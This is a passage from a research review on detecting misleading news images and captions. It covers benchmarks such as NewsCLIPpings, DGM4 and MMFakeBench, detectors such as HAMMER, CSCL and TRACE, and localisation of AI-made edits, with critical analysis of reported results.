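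Suppose a photograph of a flood has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption, 0.2 to a caption about a storm and 0.1 to one about an election. With τ at 0.07, the three exponentials are 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2, so the fraction is 0.77 and the loss is 0.26. If training raises the photograph's similarity to its own caption to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.07. The program does the same calculation for each caption against all the pictures and averages the two losses.

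Radford and colleagues trained with batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so nearly all the wrong captions for a picture were about something unrelated. A network can greatly lower its loss by recognising a picture's general subject, such as a flood, and gains less from learning to tell one flood from another.

### Genuine photographs with the wrong captions

Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, measured how easy it is to detect a caption paired with a random photograph. They gave CLIP a news caption and five photographs, the right one and four chosen at random. CLIP picked the right photograph 97% of the time without any training on news.

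They then built a harder dataset from captioned photographs published by The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post. For each caption, a program looked for a misleading picture in one of four ways:

- It chose the picture that CLIP rated most similar to the caption.
- It chose the picture whose own caption was most similar.
- It chose a picture of the same person in a different setting.
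- It chose a picture of the same type of place at a different event.

One caption described the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami. Matching the caption to pictures retrieved a photo of a flood in New York, matching it to other captions retrieved one of the president of a Japanese company, and matching by place retrieved one of a highway destroyed by an earthquake in Chile. The highway photo could easily fool a reader because it shows earthquake damage.

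Two design choices make the dataset difficult. The team filtered the false pairs so that in half of them CLIP rated the wrong picture at least as similar to the caption as the right one, so picking the picture CLIP rates as more similar is right 50% of the time. Every caption also appears twice, once with each picture, so the text alone doesn't show which pair is false. Earlier datasets swapped names in the text instead of swapping pictures. On part of one of them, a language model that read only the names was right 90% of the time, compared with 93% for a system that also used the pictures.

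The full dataset has about 988,000 pairs, and most later work uses a balanced selection of about 85,000. A classifier built on CLIP and trained on that selection was right 60% of the time, and training on all the data raised this to 66%. Luo and colleagues also showed each of 200 pairs to five workers, who were told not to use a search engine. The workers were also right 66% of the time, recognising 96% of the true pairs but only 35% of the false ones.

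Strict comparison is also unreliable because real news captions match their pictures only loosely and often mention people who are not in the photograph. In one false pair, the caption named Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally while the picture showed only Romney, but a genuine caption could easily have the same mismatch.

### Altered faces and altered words

NewsCLIPpings contains no manipulated media. Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, built DGM4, a dataset of 230,000 pairs of news pictures and text about people, taken from the same four publishers. In 152,574 of the pairs, the face, the text or both have been changed. There are two types of change to the face and two to the text, and a pair can contain at most one of each.

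| Change | How the program made it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Replaced the largest face with a random celebrity's | 66,722 |
| Face attribute | Edited the expression towards the opposite emotion | 56,411 |
| Text swap | Substituted an unrelated caption that names the same person | 43,546 |
| Text attribute | Replaced emotional words with their opposites | 18,588 |

The program changed both the face and the text in 32,693 pairs. The labels include a rectangle around each altered face and a mark on each altered word.

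Shao and colleagues published a model, HAMMER, with the dataset. It works in four steps:

1. A picture encoder describes each patch of the image with a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each word. During training, a contrastive loss pulls genuine pairs together. Unlike CLIP's, it treats manipulated pairs as wrong pairs too, so an altered caption counts in the sum below the line.
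2. Each image patch is compared with all the words, in an operation called cross-attention. From the result, HAMMER predicts a rectangle around the altered face.
3. In the other direction, each word is compared with all the patches, and HAMMER labels the word as altered or not. The word "mourn" beside a smiling face is the kind of conflict this step can pick up.
4. Two classifiers use the combined information to decide whether the pair is manipulated and which of the four changes it contains.

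In 2025, Li, Yang and colleagues, in *Unleashing the Potential of Consistency Learning*, published a successor called CSCL. It makes the comparisons more explicit. One part compares every patch with every other patch, and every word with every other word. The network learns to output 1 when both members of a couple are authentic or both are altered, and 0 when they differ. Another part compares each patch with a summary of the whole caption, and each word with a summary of the whole picture. All these scores have the same form:

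consistency = (cosine similarity + 1) / 2

CSCL gives a word with a cosine similarity to the picture of 0.6 a consistency of 0.8, and one with a similarity of −0.4 a consistency of 0.3. It marks the second word as altered because its consistency is below the cut-off of 0.5.

The table gives results on DGM4. The third row is CSCL without its consistency modules.

| Model | AUC, altered or not | IoU, altered face | F1, altered words |
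|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, adapted to the task | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| HAMMER | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CSCL without consistency modules | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| CSCL | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

More than half of the IoU improvement over HAMMER was present before the consistency modules were added, and probably comes from better pretrained encoders. The modules add about three points to both IoU and F1.

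Results in both papers suggest that the caption helps little in finding an altered face. On pairs with altered pictures, HAMMER had an AUC of 0.944, and a version given no text had 0.940. In CSCL, comparing patches with patches and words with words raised IoU for faces from 0.81 to 0.84, while comparing patches with words raised it only to 0.82. The picture helps much more in finding altered words. Without it, HAMMER's AUC on pairs with altered text fell from 0.93 to 0.76. HAMMER therefore seems to find altered faces mostly by the traces of face editing, as the detectors in earlier sections do, and to use the match between picture and text mostly to find altered words.

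### What mismatched pairs teach

A program created the conflicts in DGM4 by picking new faces at random, without regard to the caption, and by reversing expressions or emotional words to make the picture and caption clash. A model trained on these pairs learns to treat disagreement between picture and text as the sign of falsehood.

People who publish false pictures usually want the picture and the words to agree. They choose an old photograph that fits the claim or edit a picture to support it. The looted shop behind the woman with the refugee sign agreed with the caption about Paris, so a model that relies on disagreement between picture and text would have found little. For this reason, some newer datasets pair altered pictures with text written to agree with them.

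Each false caption in NewsCLIPpings is a true sentence about a different event, written in the style of a professional news caption, so the dataset has no examples of a person inventing or exaggerating a claim.

Little of HAMMER's skill is a general ability to compare pictures with words. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained it on 200,000 examples from NewsCLIPpings, whose pictures contain no face edits to detect. It was right only 64% of the time on that dataset, where guessing would score 50%, compared with 86% on DGM4.

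### Finding earlier uses of the picture

A fact-checker rarely decides from the picture and caption alone. The usual method is to search for earlier copies, read what their publishers wrote, and compare the date, place and people with the new claim. A program can follow the same steps:

1. Search the web with the picture, and collect the captions and dates of any copies.
2. Search with the caption, and collect other pictures of the event it describes.
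3. List the people, places and dates in both sets of results, and look for conflicts.

*Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025) describes an extension of NewsCLIPpings that supplies the people and things a program recognised in each picture, images found by searching with the caption, and captions found by searching with the image. In the Fukushima example, one earlier caption that mentions Chile would reveal the mismatch that CLIP's similarity score does not show.

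Of the three comparisons, date gives the strongest evidence, because a picture that was online before an event can't show that event. The Moscow footage was a few years older than the headline, so one dated copy would have shown that the two didn't belong together. A conflict over place is weaker evidence, since one caption may name a city and another the district. A conflict over people is weaker still, because captions name people who aren't in the frame.

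A search can also expose an edit by turning up the original, such as the London photograph behind the Paris composite.

However, finding no earlier copy of a picture proves nothing, because a new genuine photograph has none either. When a false caption spreads quickly, most copies online may repeat it, so a program that counts captions could accept the false one. Benchmarks also make searching look easier than it is in the first hours of a news story. The pictures in NewsCLIPpings come from published articles that may still be online, and Luo and colleagues barred their workers from searching so that they wouldn't find those articles. Without searching, the workers were right 59% of the time on pairs where they said a search would help, and 76% of the time on the rest.

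*D-SECURE* (2026) combines both approaches, using HAMMER to look for altered faces and words and DEFAME, a fact-checking system, to gather evidence with web tools. Each can catch fakes the other misses, because HAMMER has no access to outside facts and a web search may not reveal a small change to a face.

Another option is to rely on the knowledge a large vision-language model already has. Shen and colleagues tested this with 200 multiple-choice questions on the kind of general knowledge needed to spot false news. Vision-language models were right 96% of the time, compared with 41% for older networks such as CLIP. But the models used this knowledge poorly. Without special training, four large ones, all from 2025 or earlier, were right on only 58% to 62% of NewsCLIPpings pairs.

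Shen and colleagues propose CORE, a method that trains a model on 14,000 false news items. Each item has a note of which two elements conflict and whether each comes from the picture, the caption or general knowledge. In "Donald Trump wins the football award", for instance, the man conflicts with the prize. Training pushes the model's internal representations of the two elements apart and teaches the model to describe the conflict in words. The team used web searches to prepare the notes, but the trained model receives only the picture and the caption.

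Two small vision-language models, each trained with CORE and then on 200,000 NewsCLIPpings examples, reached 82% and 83% accuracy, compared with 71% and 74% for the same models without CORE. With only 500 examples, accuracy was about 70% with CORE and 57% without. The better model still gets about one pair in six wrong. General knowledge also can't replace a search when the event is recent or when nothing in the picture identifies the place.

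### When nobody knows which part is false

In all these tests, the kind of falsehood is in effect known in advance, but a news desk doesn't know whether the picture, the text or the pairing is at fault. *MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines the three possibilities in a test of 11,000 picture-text pairs. Of these, 30% are genuine, 30% have a false text with a supporting picture, 10% have a true text with a false picture, and 30% have a picture and text that don't belong together.

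The false texts include rumours from fact-checking sites and others written by ChatGPT. Their pictures are either generated or chosen from real news to match the text. Half of the false pictures are edited images from Reddit. Ten volunteers selected 550 that conflict with the facts, leaving out those with only cosmetic changes. The other half are generated, such as one of the Queen's face appearing in the Thames.

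People made the four-way choice correctly for 38% of the validation set, according to *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, scored 30% with an ordinary prompt, which is what it would get by giving every pair the same label. Liu, Li and colleagues raised its accuracy to 41% with MMD-Agent, a procedure in which the model checks the text, the picture and the match between them in turn, with access to sources such as Wikipedia.

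Li, Zhang and colleagues report 61% for their model, UMFDet, but their paper gives the same figure in a table of four-way results and in a table of true-or-false results. That would be a clear improvement on the four-way task but a poor result on the true-or-false task, where 70% of the pairs are false and a program that called everything false would beat it.

UMFDet is a vision-language model with three specialised sub-networks, for real posts, human-made falsehoods and AI-made ones, and a router that chooses among them. Its developers trained it on OmniFake, their own dataset of 98,592 image-text pairs. About half are real, 24,726 are misleading posts that people wrote on Reddit, and the remaining quarter were altered with AI tools. The table gives the F1 score for each class on OmniFake's test pairs. HAMMER was trained on the same data.

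| Class | Picture | Text | HAMMER | UMFDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Genuine | Genuine | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Human-crafted | Genuine | Misleading, written by a person | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Vision manipulation | Edited or generated | Genuine | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Text manipulation | Genuine | Altered by a language model | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Mixed manipulation | Edited or generated | Altered by a language model | 0.74 | 0.74 |

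UMFDet most often mistook text manipulation for human-crafted misinformation. Both classes pair a genuine picture with misleading words and differ only in who wrote them, so this error lowers the score but matters less to a journalist. It also sometimes confused vision manipulation with mixed manipulation, meaning it detected the altered picture but misclassified the text. Occasionally it labeled real posts as text-manipulated, which is a more harmful error. Eight master's students who sorted 600 picture-text pairs were right 40% of the time and frequently confused the human-crafted, text-manipulated and mixed classes.

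UMFDet's overall accuracy was 82.5% on OmniFake but 52% on 100 current news items that the team collected separately, where HAMMER scored 48%. With so few items, the difference between the models could be chance, but UMFDet's 30-point drop is too large for that. One likely cause is that its training pushes the similarity of picture and text towards 1 for real posts and towards −1 for human-made falsehoods. This works when false posts reuse pictures unrelated to their claims, but fails when the picture fits the false claim.

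### Signs of harmful editing as an extra clue

Evidence of editing can also help in judging the whole post. In *Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a manipulation detector on 13,924 Twitter posts. It flagged the pictures in 66% of false posts and 10% of true ones. The edits in true posts were mostly harmless, such as watermarks or cosmetic changes. These percentages depend on the detector's own errors, and the posts contain only 514 different pictures, so a few widely shared fakes could change the percentages a lot.

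Their method, HAVC-M4D, adds two lists of numbers to the usual features of text and picture. One describes whether the picture has been manipulated, and the other whether the manipulation looks harmful. Misinformation datasets have no labels for either, so the team found substitutes:

- For manipulation, a separate network learns from CASIA, a dataset of tampered photographs, and from copy-move edits that a program makes to the posts' own pictures. Its predictions then serve as labels.
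- For harm, the method assumes that any edit in a true post is harmless. Edits in false posts could be of either kind, so it treats them as unlabelled examples and learns what separates them from the harmless ones.

The harm feature therefore reflects which edited pictures tend to accompany false posts in the training data. It doesn't measure what the person who made the edit intended.

Wang and colleagues added the two features to nine existing detectors on four datasets. The average gain across all measures was between 0.9 and 1.8 points. The table shows accuracy for a basic model that combines text and picture, and for SV-FEND, a video detector that also uses sound, comments and information about the user.

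| Dataset | Existing detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop, celebrity news | Basic model | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Weibo, Chinese social media | Basic model | 90.9% | 91.6% |
| Twitter | Basic model | 65.1% | 66.3% |
| FakeSV, Chinese short videos | SV-FEND | 79.0% | 80.7% |

On GossipCop, the gain is about 17 more correct answers among some 2,570 test articles. For BMR, another existing detector, accuracy on Weibo was 90.2% with neither feature, 90.9% with the harm feature alone, 91.1% with the manipulation feature alone and 91.7% with both. The manipulation feature seems to help slightly more, although the differences are small.

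The manipulation network is small and was trained mainly on splices and copy-move edits. Wang and colleagues found that its confidence was low for a picture with altered colours. A stronger localisation network might contribute more.

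## Edits that fit the rest of the picture

The White House's version of the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest kept the scene but changed her expression from composed to distraught. Pasting in a crying face from another photograph would have given a localisation network plenty to find, and the light on the face might have come from the wrong side. Without Kristi Noem's earlier post for comparison, a weeping woman under arrest would not look out of place.

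A consistent edit is a local edit that changes what a picture means but still fits its surroundings in look and content. People find the result plausible, and the edit leaves weak traces. Researchers sometimes measure the change in meaning, the plausibility or the traces, and draw conclusions about one of the others.

### Plausibility, traces and meaning

An edit can fool people and still be easy for a network to find. In *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) used the vision-language model GPT-4o to sort pictures from DiQuID, their collection of 95,839 inpainted images, by how convincing they were. GPT-4o first judged whether a picture looked realistic. If so, it compared the picture with the untouched original twice, in opposite orders. The team called an edit deceiving if GPT-4o labeled only the edited picture authentic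 at least once, or labeled both pictures authentic both times.

Forty-two people then judged 1,000 images, half of them unaltered. They recognised 74% of the edits that GPT-4o had rated unrealistic, but only 35% of the deceiving ones. After training on other DiQuID images, TruFor detected 99% of the deceiving ones.

Traces can also be weak or misleading for reasons unrelated to meaning. Super-resolution programs enlarge a picture by inventing fine detail, and many people use them just to sharpen blurry photographs. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF2*, found that running an edited picture through such a program significantly weakens the evidence that detectors rely on. They also note that a detector of generated images can flag an authentic photograph that someone has enhanced with a generative model.

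How much an edit changes a picture's meaning is harder to measure than how much of the picture it covers, because meaning depends on what the picture showed before and on what viewers know. The shadow added to Alice Weidel's upper lip covers very few pixels but makes her resemble Hitler, while replacing a blue sky with a starry one may change half the frame without misleading anyone.

### How an editor makes a new region fit

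In an inpainting program, the user marks a region and often describes what should appear there. A diffusion model that works on a compressed grid of the image replaces the marked cells with noise. As it removes the noise, it uses both the surrounding cells and any description, so the new content tends to match the light, colours and focus of the scene.

The decoder then redraws the whole picture, including the unmarked parts. A program can keep that output, which gives a regenerated picture, or paste only the marked region into the original, which gives a pasted one. Pasting uses the same alpha blending as a face swap. Adobe's Firefly, which Mareen and colleagues used through Photoshop, softens the border of the pasted region with a gradient.

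A pasted picture keeps the camera's pixels outside the marked region, while a regenerated picture has new pixels there that only resemble the originals. In one of Mareen and colleagues' examples, a model asked to add skis also slightly changed a person's teeth, sunglasses and beard. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured such changes across DiQuID and found that pixels outside the edit changed by about 10 of 255 brightness levels on average in regenerated pictures, and by less than one level in pasted ones.

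Instruction-based editors usually regenerate the whole image, because the user never marks a region to edit. *PromptForge-350k* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these editors, including Google's Nano-Banana, also crop the picture slightly, so the edited copy no longer lines up with the original.

### One altered region or a whole redrawn picture

Suppose a camera's noise has a strength of 4 brightness levels, but an editor's decoder reproduces noise with a strength of only 1. The edit covers 2% of the frame, about as much as a face 200 pixels across in a 1,920 by 1,080 picture.

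| Version | Noise inside the edit | Noise elsewhere | Average over the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pasted | 1 | 4 | 3.94 |
| Regenerated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A localisation network needs a region that stands out from the rest of the image, and only the pasted version has one. The regenerated version differs from ordinary photographs everywhere, which makes it easier for a whole-image detector to catch. The pasted version is harder for that detector because the edit barely changes the average over the whole image.

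Localisation results follow this pattern. In *TGIF*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) tested localisation networks on about 75,000 pictures from three inpainting models. The networks could find pasted edits but failed on regenerated ones. The table gives IoU on DiQuID, which contains both kinds. PSCC-Net is a localisation network from 2022.

| Network | Pasted, as released | Pasted, retrained on DiQuID | Regenerated, as released | Regenerated, retrained on DiQuID |
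|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSCC-Net | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| CAT-Net | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| MMFusion | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| TruFor | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Regeneration evidently leaves some traces of the edit, since a retrained TruFor finds most of the altered area. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the editor rebuilds camera-recorded content outside the edit but invents content inside it from the instruction and the context. The two parts can differ subtly in texture even though the same decoder produced both.

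The evidence that regeneration makes whole-image detection easier comes from older generators. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors trained on photographs and fully generated images but no inpainted ones. The best detector, built on DINOv3, had an average AUC of 0.95 on pictures regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.91 on pictures regenerated by its successor, SDXL. Its AUC was 0.69 on the whole TGIF collection, which also includes pasted edits, and 0.52, close to chance, on edits by the newer FLUX.1 models.

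Pooling all the generators reverses the order, with an AUC of 0.71 for pasted edits and 0.60 for regenerated ones. But the pool is unbalanced, because nearly half of its edited pictures come from BR-Gen, a collection of pasted edits. Four of BR-Gen's five inpainting models redrew an average of 56% of the frame, while the FLUX.1 edits cover 5.5% on average. In their conclusion, Pandolfini and colleagues list regeneration among both the easy and the difficult cases, which fits these mixed figures.

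When the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, all three detectors performed near chance. A changed expression in a news photograph usually covers less than that, so a whole-image detector would probably miss it if the editor pasted the altered face back into the original. If the editor regenerated the whole picture, the detector might catch the edit, provided it can recognize the traces that generator leaves.

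### How far localisation networks fall on AI edits

Most published localisation networks were trained on splices, copy-moves and older kinds of removal. Several teams have built large collections of AI edits to test these networks and train new ones. For one collection, DiQuID (called SAGI in other papers), a language model picked an object in each photograph and described a replacement in detail, and an inpainting program drew it.

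Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zooming In on Fakes*, argue that such collections teach networks to look for objects. They built BR-Gen from edits to scenery. A vision-language model described each photograph, and a program changed a phrase in the description, for example from "the blue sky" to "the starry sky". An inpainting model then redrew that part of the picture. The team discarded results that looked damaged or didn't match the new description.

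In *COCO-Inpaint*, Yan, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied which features of an edit matter. They combined six inpainting models with four ways of drawing the mask, with and without a text description, for 48 combinations. They applied all 48 to each of 3,000 training photographs and one random combination to each of the others.

Instruction-based edits pose an extra problem, because nobody has drawn a mask to train on. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LocateEdit-Bench*, had ChatGPT work out which object each instruction concerned. SAM3, a network that outlines objects named in words, then drew the mask. Wang and colleagues compared the pictures themselves:

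1. A program matches distinctive points in the original and the edited picture and shifts one to line up with the other.
2. DINOv3 describes each patch of both pictures with a list of numbers.
3. Patches whose two lists differ by more than an automatically chosen cut-off count as edited.

Both methods make mistakes. Volunteers who checked 200 of Wang and colleagues' masks found 172 accurate, 20 slightly wrong and 8 badly wrong. The errors mostly involved changes of colour alone, to which DINOv3 is not very sensitive. A mask made this way might therefore leave out Levy Armstrong's darkened skin. Wu and colleagues' masks cover the whole named object even if the editor changed only part of it, and they miss any changes elsewhere in the image.

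| Collection | Edited images | Editors | What the edits change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiQuID | 95,839 | Five inpainting programs, mostly based on Stable Diffusion | An object |
| BR-Gen | 150,000 | Five inpainting models, two of them GANs | Sky, ground, walls, plants or the whole background |
| COCO-Inpaint | 238,302 | Six diffusion models, including one from FLUX.1 | Objects, boxes around objects, and random shapes |
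| LocateEdit-Bench | 231,000 | Qwen-Image-Edit, Flux-Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL | An object added, swapped or given a new attribute |
| PromptForge-350k | 354,258 | Nano-Banana, BAGEL, Flux-Kontext and Step1X-Edit | Eight tasks, including pose, text and portrait edits |

The largest fall in performance is on BR-Gen, where five released localisation networks had an IoU of at most 0.052, although the edits are often large and always pasted. Four of the five were more likely to flag an untouched photograph than an edited one. SparseViT, for example, flagged 20% of the edited pictures and 27% of the authentic ones. Its IoU rose to 0.82 after retraining on BR-Gen. A new network by Cai and colleagues, which spreads the evidence from a suspicious region across the rest of the image, reached 0.91.

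Changing a detector's design can recover some of the lost performance without new training data, but adding such data recovers more. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries*, tested a 2025 network called Mesorch after training it on conventional forgeries. Its F1 was 0.84 on one of the older test sets and 0.19 on a sample of DiQuID. Their method proposes changes to Mesorch's mask and accepts each one only as far as the forensic evidence supports it. This raised F1 on DiQuID to 0.32. Adding DiQuID pictures to the training set raised both systems' F1 to 0.74.

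The same team tested Mesorch on AutoSplice, a set of news photographs edited with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The model's F1 was 0.40, or 0.67 when they scored the better of its mask and the inverse. So in many pictures it separated the edited region from the rest but marked the unedited part as altered.

### Editors missing from the training data

Retraining a detector helps only with editing tools that resemble those in its training set. When Yan and colleagues trained five networks on edits from one inpainting model, the networks had F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.90 on that model's edits but 0.19 to 0.25 across all six models. IML-ViT, trained on all six, did better on edits from the newest, FLUX.1 (0.92), than on those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.73).

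Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on instruction-based editors with their own network, ICL-Net. It combines an ordinary view of the picture with one that keeps only fine detail. During training, a contrastive loss teaches the network to represent edited patches as similar to one another and different from the authentic patches of the same picture. Removing this loss lowered IoU by 17 points out of 100, while removing the fine-detail view lowered it by 2.6. The team then left one editor at a time out of training.

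| Editor | IoU, editor in training | IoU, editor left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-Banana | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| BAGEL | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Flux-Kontext | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Nano-Banana is the only closed system of the four, and Wang and colleagues suspect that closed editors leave different traces from open ones. One example can't establish that, but newsrooms are likely to encounter images from closed editors, since many people edit pictures with commercial apps.

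On LocateEdit-Bench, eight networks retrained on all four editors had average IoUs between 0.60 and 0.77. Most did worse on the other editors when trained on only one. SegFormer, a network designed to outline objects, did best. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding these edits requires reasoning about meaning. A simpler explanation is that the edits' masks follow the outlines of objects, which SegFormer is good at drawing.

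Other experiments show the same bias towards objects. ObjectFormer, one of the networks that Yan and colleagues trained on every mask type, had an F1 of 0.61 when the edit followed the outline of an object and 0.32 when it followed a random polygon. Mareen and colleagues found that training localisation networks on regenerated pictures with edited objects helped the networks find such edits, but tests with randomly placed masks revealed a moderate bias towards objects. A network with that bias can score well by marking the most prominent object in the picture.

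### Choosing the region that decides the meaning

In *Semantic Manipulation Localization*, published in April 2026, Tan, Lu and colleagues turn this attention to objects into a method. They observe that viewers take most of a picture's meaning from a few small regions, and that a skilled edit to one of them can change the meaning while closely matching its surroundings. They argue that networks trained to look for irregular pixels will therefore miss such edits, and that a localisation network should first work out which regions carry the meaning.

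To make training examples, they needed a way to find the region that matters most in a photograph. They measured how much a caption changes when a program hides each region:

1. A network marks the most eye-catching object in the photograph.
2. A clustering program divides that object into three to five regions.
3. For each region, the program hides it and has a captioning model describe what remains.
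4. A language model such as ChatGPT compares each new caption with the caption of the full photograph. It first asks whether the main subject has become something else, and if not, whether the subject's state, attributes or actions have changed.
5. The region whose removal changes the account of the subject most becomes the target, and people check the choice.

Another prompt then has a language model write an instruction to make the scene more negative, and an editing model applies it inside the chosen region. People remove edits that fail, barely change the meaning, or have obvious flaws.

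In the arrest photograph, this procedure would probably choose Levy Armstrong's face or upper body. It is less certain to identify her expression as the decisive detail, because it can detect only the aspects of meaning that the captioning model describes. If the caption said only that an officer was leading a woman away, hiding her mouth might not change it.

The procedure produced 4,899 of the dataset's 23,632 edited pictures, about a fifth. Every edited picture in the dataset is paired with an authentic one and has a mask. Another 1,728 come from older forgery collections and were included only if the altered region mostly overlaps an eye-catching object. The remaining 17,005 are splices, copy-moves and removals that programs made from photographs with a prominent subject. These edits affect an important object but do not necessarily change what the picture means, as when a program pastes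 a second dog into a picture of a dog.

### How TRACE works

Tan and colleagues trained a model called TRACE on this dataset. It receives only the edited picture and works in three stages:

1. Semantic anchoring finds the parts of the picture that carry meaning. TRACE uses the encoder of SAM3 with its weights frozen, because SAM3 is already good at grouping pixels into objects. The team trains small added components and the decoder, which produces a rough mask.
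2. Perturbation sensing adds fine detail that SAM3 might overlook. A wavelet transform splits each colour channel into a smoothed copy and three maps of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. TRACE discards the smoothed copy. It combines the maps with noise residuals from the steganalysis filters that older localisation networks use, and feeds the result into several layers of the frozen encoder, so the rough mask reflects it.
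3. Constrained reasoning revises the rough mask. TRACE derives one stream of features for the altered content and one for its outline, and interleaves them position by position. A network then reads the combined sequence along rows and columns, forwards and backwards. A learned gate decides how much of the outline information to add at each position, and the output is the final mask.

The simplest wavelet shows what the second stage keeps. For two neighbouring pixels with values 100 and 104, it stores their average, 102, and half their difference, 2. Differences are near zero in smooth patches and larger in noise, in texture and at edges.

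Tan and colleagues describe the third stage as testing whether a suspected region makes sense semantically. The training loss, however, only compares the predicted mask and outline with the true ones. It uses no caption, instruction or description of the change, so any knowledge of meaning has to come from SAM3's training or from the choice of examples.

Tan and colleagues retrained seven earlier methods on their data and compared them with TRACE. The table gives IoU on the full test set and on the part made with the caption procedure. SAM2-UNet is a network for outlining eye-catching objects, and the other six are localisation networks.

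| Method | Full test set | Meaning-changing subset |
|---|---|---|
| HDFNet | 0.462 | 0.353 |
| CFL-Net | 0.459 | 0.467 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.601 | 0.622 |
| IML-ViT | 0.672 | 0.680 |
| MMFusion | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| EITLNet | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| SAM2-UNet | 0.702 | 0.742 |
| TRACE | 0.789 | 0.847 |

### Whether the traces really vanish

TRACE is clearly the most accurate model in this comparison, but its lead doesn't show why it works. Six of the seven earlier methods did better on the subset than on the full test set, which also contains conventional forgeries. EITLNet gained more than ten points out of 100, and only HDFNet did worse. If meaning-changing edits left too few traces for ordinary localisation networks, those networks should have done worse on the subset.

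Tan and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the subset's smaller size and lower diversity, and maintain that it is the harder test. Lower diversity is a good explanation, but it weakens their claim that the subset is harder. They cite only one editing model for this subset, InstructPix2Pix, from 2023, and networks trained on thousands of its edits could learn its particular traces.

TRACE also searches for traces itself. Its base network, SAM3 with a trained decoder, had an IoU of 0.749 on the full test set, already above the best earlier method. Adding wavelet maps and noise residuals, which capture fine detail, raised this to 0.770, and the reasoning stage added about as much again, bringing it to 0.789. More than half of TRACE's lead over the earlier method came from starting with a stronger general-purpose network.

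A blurring test gives some evidence on the other side. After a slight blur, TRACE's IoU was 0.790, almost the same as on unblurred pictures, while IML-ViT's fell from 0.672 to 0.288 and MVSS-Net's from 0.601 to 0.132. TRACE evidently depends much less on fine detail than they do. But the older networks' drop also implies that the unblurred pictures contained fine traces that those networks were using. The scores appear to cover the full test set, so they can't show what happens on the meaning-changing edits alone.

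A network could also score well without recognising traces or a change of meaning, just by marking eye-catching objects, because nearly every edit in this dataset lies on one. SAM2-UNet, which was not designed for forensics, tied with EITLNet for the best earlier score on the subset. Tan and colleagues report only pixel-level measures and give no separate rate of false marks on the untouched originals. If TRACE also marked Levy Armstrong's face in Noem's version of the photograph, it would be finding important regions rather than edits.

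These results therefore don't show that traces vanish from meaning-changing edits. For an editor included in training, either usable traces remain or the position of the edit reveals it. Deciding between these explanations, and testing whether TRACE responds to meaning at all, requires an editor that none of the networks was trained on.

Such a test could use Nano-Banana, the editor on which ICL-Net performed worst when that editor was left out of training. Nano-Banana would apply the same instructions to the same regions of the same photographs as InstructPix2Pix did, so that only the editor changed. If Tan and colleagues are right, TRACE would keep most of its 0.847 score while the older networks' scores fell sharply. If TRACE's score fell just as far, TRACE was relying on traces left by InstructPix2Pix.

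The test would need two more sets of pictures to rule out guessing by position. One would contain the untouched originals, on which a good network should mark nothing. In the other, the editor would redraw an important region without changing its meaning, for example by replacing a neutral face with another neutral face. A network that marked these harmless edits as readily as the harmful ones would be detecting editing, which is useful to a journalist, but not changes in meaning.

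Results on PromptForge-350k suggest that attention to content may not solve the problem by itself. ICL-Net gets most of its accuracy from features of the ordinary picture and loses little without its fine-detail view. But its IoU on Nano-Banana edits fell by more than half when training included no images from that editor.

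## Pictures and captions altered to tell the same false story

An edit can fit the rest of a photograph and still contradict the caption. If someone puts one politician's face on another's body, the caption still names the politician whose face was replaced. The forger can remove the contradiction by changing the name. Coordinated manipulation means publishing an altered picture with text written or changed to match it.

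Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coherence Trap*, argue that coordinated manipulation defeats existing detectors, and each team built a dataset to demonstrate it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Detectors that examine a picture together with its caption look for a mismatch between the two.
2. A person who sets out to deceive makes the picture and the caption agree.
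3. These detectors therefore fail against deliberate deception.

The conclusion follows only if the detectors have nothing but the mismatch to go on.

### Detectors use more than the mismatch

*Decoupling and Regulating Modality Heads for Fake News Detection under Missing Modality* (2026) describes checking whether text and picture agree as one approach among several. Other detectors combine features of both without comparing them, draw on outside knowledge or build on large vision-language models. According to *Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features* (2026), however, most existing methods concentrate on whether the meanings of text and picture match and overlook whether the picture is authentic. HAMMER is an exception, since it found altered pictures in DGM4 almost as well without the caption as with it.

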